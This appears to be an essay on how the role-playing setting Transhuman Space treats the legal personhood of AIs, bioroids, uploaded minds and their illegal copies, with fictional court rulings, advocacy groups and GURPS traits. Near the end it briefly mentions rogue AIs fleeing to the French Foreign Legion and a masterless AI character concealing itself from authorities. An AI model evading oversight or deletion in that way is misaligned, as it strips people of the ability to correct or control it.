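In *Sanchez v. Massachusetts Institute of Technology* (2068), Massachusetts attorney general Julia Kennedy Sanchez sues on behalf of LOGOS, an AI created by a federally funded project at MIT. She argues that LOGOS is a minor with no family and therefore a ward of the state, and that MIT is holding it in slavery. She wants the state's social services department to have custody. The argument is ingenious because the law already provides for children without parents, but it works only if LOGOS is a person.

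The Supreme Court decides that LOGOS isn't a person. According to the ruling, the people who wrote the Constitution and its amendments never meant "person" to include nonhumans. Many of them believed in angels and demons, which are sapient but not human, so they hadn't overlooked the possibility of nonhuman minds. Whether LOGOS can reason therefore makes no difference. The judges acknowledge that some people find this repugnant, but say that a court has no authority to amend the Constitution.

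The decision is a compromise among six justices, who also declare it immoral to treat such minds as mere property. The pan-sapient rights movement, which wants equal treatment for every mind that can reason, objects to the denial of personhood. The Born Human Movement, its main opponent, fears that the remark about property is a sign of future intervention. Both movements had hoped that new justices would change the Court's position, but medical nanotechnology keeps the current ones alive.

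The dispute then moves to the legislatures, where the Born Human Movement prevails at first. It secures limited anti-cruelty laws that protect sapient AIs (SAIs) without giving them any real rights. An SAI's legal status is then roughly that of a dog in American law today. A later ruling implies that the Constitution doesn't protect an SAI from destruction, and Ehrbar doesn't say whether the anti-cruelty laws do.

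### Bioroids

A few years later, the Born Human Movement tries to restrict bioroids in the same way. Bioroids are artificial people of flesh and blood, not software, but their case helps show which restrictions the Court will allow. The movement's own moderates think the attempt goes too far. Only a handful of states pass control laws, and the Supreme Court strikes them down.

In *Smith v. Michigan*, the Court rules that Ashley Smith, a "Sea Shepherd" (apparently a model of bioroid), is a person and a citizen. Even if genetic changes put her outside the species *Homo sapiens*, the Court regards them as an extension of the genetic differences between races, and the law already forbids discrimination based on those differences. Smith was assembled from vat-grown cells, but doctors also intervene in natural births to various degrees, and the Court finds no degree of intervention that cancels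 the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantees of citizenship and equal protection.

This is hard to reconcile with the LOGOS decision. The drafters of the Fourteenth Amendment were surely not thinking of people assembled from vat-grown cells, so a court that cared only about their intentions might have ruled against Smith as well. She seems to have won because she is recognizably a variation on a human being. Jordan Richards of the Born Human Movement rejects even that, and considers bioroids machines that happen to be made of meat.

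Bioroids have personhood, but under federal pressure every state passes a compromise law that makes them legally children from assembly until the age of majority, usually 18. Pan-sapient groups want to shorten this childhood to a few years. Vermont tries to do so, but a state court rules that letting bioroids become adults sooner discriminates against people born naturally, which violates the equal protection clause of Vermont's constitution. The U.S. Supreme Court declines to review the ruling because it involves no federal law.

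Ehrbar doesn't say who acts as a bioroid's guardian. This matters because bioroids have a list price, and if the buyer is also the guardian, a bioroid's childhood could amount to 18 years of service. American law at least sets an end date for the arrangement. Stoddard describes bioroids as narrowly trained laborers with limited rights, even in most societies that call themselves free. He saw the concept as a revival of indentured servitude, if not outright slavery, and found it "creepy and even dystopian". His players never wanted to explore it.

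### Ghosts and their copies

Ghosts, which are uploaded human minds, split the Born Human Movement so badly that it collapses. While the movement is inactive, Congress passes an act recognizing a ghost as the legal continuation of the person whose brain the scan destroyed.

The Supreme Court upholds the ghosts' citizenship in *Soros v. Zapata*. The Constitution lets Congress set the rules for naturalization and doesn't limit whom or what it may naturalize, so Congress can make ghosts citizens. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states from curtailing the privileges of citizens, so no state can declare a ghost a nonperson. The Court also relies on the legal personhood of corporations, which aren't human either. Ehrbar calls these arguments "thin reeds" and says that in practice the Court was upholding a popular consensus.

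They are weak. Naturalization is for people who aren't already citizens, but a ghost who continues an American's life should have been a citizen all along. Neither argument depends on the ghost's human past, so by the same reasoning Congress could make LOGOS a citizen. Wayland Munez of the Alliance for Biosapience, which opposes rights for ghosts, complains that the Founders never intended Congress to have the right to make things citizens. This kind of argument defeated LOGOS, but the Court doesn't accept it here.

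The act allows only one copy of a person to be active at a time, and activating another is a felony punishable by two to ten years in prison. The law classes the extra copy, called a xox, as a nonperson along with all other SAIs, and forbids it to exist. When supporters of pan-sapient rights challenge this, the Court rules that a xox isn't different enough from an SAI to have constitutional protection from destruction.

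Suppose Tanith Hecate, the adventurer who woke up as a ghost in a robot body, makes a backup and activates it a minute later. The two minds have practically the same memories, skills and IQ, but one is a citizen who faces prison, while the other has no rights and faces deletion. No test of reasoning or feeling could distinguish them. American rights therefore depend on legal continuity with a human being, whatever the mind's abilities. An SAI cleverer than either Tanith is also a nonperson because it has no human predecessor.

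The rule makes more sense as a way to protect elections, since a ghost with a thousand citizen copies could swing a local vote. But that risk is a reason to deny the copies a vote and hardly justifies deleting them. Masters notes that some people in the setting dismiss the fear of copies as a neurotic attachment to outdated ideas of identity.

Honest mistakes would also be awkward. If a ghost disappears in the asteroid belt, her family may restore a backup, believing she is gone, and then she may come home. Ehrbar doesn't say which of the two would keep her citizenship, so a GM could build an adventure on the question.

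### The two camps

Edina Smith, who speaks for Sapient Rights Watch, says that sapient beings are people regardless of what the Court said. Her principle has the advantage of treating identical minds identically, but it goes further than her organization's position. The game counts LAIs, the middle grade of AI, as sapient, so under her principle an ordinary secretarial program would be a person. Sapient Rights Watch asks only that SAIs get the same rights as ghosts, and for now it mostly defends the existing ghost and bioroid laws against repeal. Most of its members want special protection for uplifted animals, which have enhanced intelligence, but don't think they are ready for full citizenship.

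Members of the Pansapient Action League call the ownership of AIs slavery and commit property crimes against biotech companies, the offices of firms that program SAIs, and federal law-enforcement buildings.

Their opponents, the biochauvinists, disagree about whom to exclude. The Alliance for Biosapience, the largest mainstream group, lobbies to repeal the ghosts' rights. The Born Human Movement, which has since reorganized, defends ghosts and wants to take rights away from bioroids. Apparently, the Alliance cares most about whether someone has a living body, and Born Human about whether they began as a human. The Biolife Defense Committee began as a labor union campaign against automation and became the most extreme of the three. Investigators have repeatedly looked into whether its chapters were involved in vandalism and the destruction of ghosts.

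At a rally in Washington, Biolife's supporters chant that the man is dead, though his ghost still runs, and that someone should delete the ghost. Stoddard doesn't call for deleting anybody, but he agrees that the man is dead. The setting treats uploading as survival and even immortality, while he always felt that it amounted to killing oneself to make a copy, and that this was reproduction.

If he is right, a ghost is more like a child of the dead person. The naturalization argument would then fit fairly well, since the ghost would be a new citizen. But the ghost would have no automatic claim to the dead person's property, and a second copy would be a sibling with as good a claim to exist as the first. The one-copy rule depends on the theory that the person survives as the ghost, or at least on a legal fiction to that effect. Stoddard's first group of players chose characters with varied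 opinions about this, and the disagreement did no harm to the game.

Players can also try to change public opinion. Zeigler, who wrote *Fifth Wave*, offers unofficial third edition rules for memetics, the setting's science of designing ideas that spread. One of his examples is "Support bioroid emancipation." Under his rules, a campaigner with a skill of 16 who spends a week preparing that message for 10,000 people has an effective skill of 18, although a roll of 17 or 18 always fails in GURPS. A roll of 10 succeeds by 8, which wins over about 8% of the audience, or 800 people. Delivering the message costs $1,000. These rates assume an idea that doesn't go against conventional wisdom, so bioroid emancipation may do worse. A critical failure on the web can create a free meme, the kind of rogue program that people delete on sight.

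### Outside the United States

America's compromise doesn't apply worldwide. Zeigler made China the leading military power and the European Union the leader in technology, with the United States third, so that no country could dominate.

The E.U. appears to be the best place for an AI to live. HEUROS-EPSILON, the engineer with several bodies, is a "Citizen SAI-7" in Strasbourg, according to Masters. In Ehrbar's America she would be a nonperson. Her LAI secretary is also sapient by the game's definition, but Masters describes it as an assistant she controls and doesn't mention it having citizenship.

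The fan-written wiki Tropedia compares more countries, though without page references. In its account, most countries treat AIs and uplifted animals as property, bioroids as permanent minors, and ghosts as full citizens. The E.U. gives full citizenship to bioroids and SAIs. The Islamic Caliphate accepts SAIs as people but bans ghosts as abominations, the reverse of the American position, and the contributor guesses that the reason is religious. Permanent minority is harsher than American law, which lets bioroids eventually reach adulthood, so either the United States is an exception or the wiki is simplifying.

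Europe is much stricter about human genes. Stoddard calls it the heartland of preservationism, an ideology that combines environmentalism with caution about altering the human genome, and a Genetic Regulatory Agency enforces this view. Some campaigners for nonhumans are also dissatisfied with Europe. Some people accuse Uplift Rights Now, a Los Angeles group, of kidnapping uplifted animals and shipping them to the E.U., but its spokesmen reply that they wouldn't do that because the Europeans are oppressive too.

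A fugitive machine mind might try to join the French Foreign Legion. Steve Jackson Games' *Wish List for Transhuman Space* (2015), a call for book proposals, describes the Legion of 2100 as a sanctuary for the hunted that can take in renegade bioroids and rogue AIs, sometimes after a quiet background check. The company also says the game needs more than *Fifth Wave*'s outlines of the major powers, so a GM may have to invent the local law when the heroes cross a border.

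### Legal status on the character sheet

The rules represent a mind's legal position mainly through handicaps. One is Social Stigma, the GURPS trait for belonging to a group that society looks down on. Its Subjugated version is mainly for slaves and servants, but Masters also gives it to the free meme, which serves nobody, so it can also represent a lack of protection.

In his third edition notes on ready-made characters, Masters suggests Tanganyika or Uganda as the group's home. SAIs have no citizenship in that part of Africa, and Gellert, the masterless SAI in the dog's implant, shouldn't be at large. Masters gives Gellert a Secret worth −10 points, which is a fact that would get the character into trouble if it came out.

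This handicap depends on where Gellert is. If the group moved to Strasbourg and Gellert became a citizen, Gellert would have nothing left to hide, and the same program would be worth 10 points more. An illegal copy in the United States would presumably need a more serious Secret, because it would be deleted if discovered.
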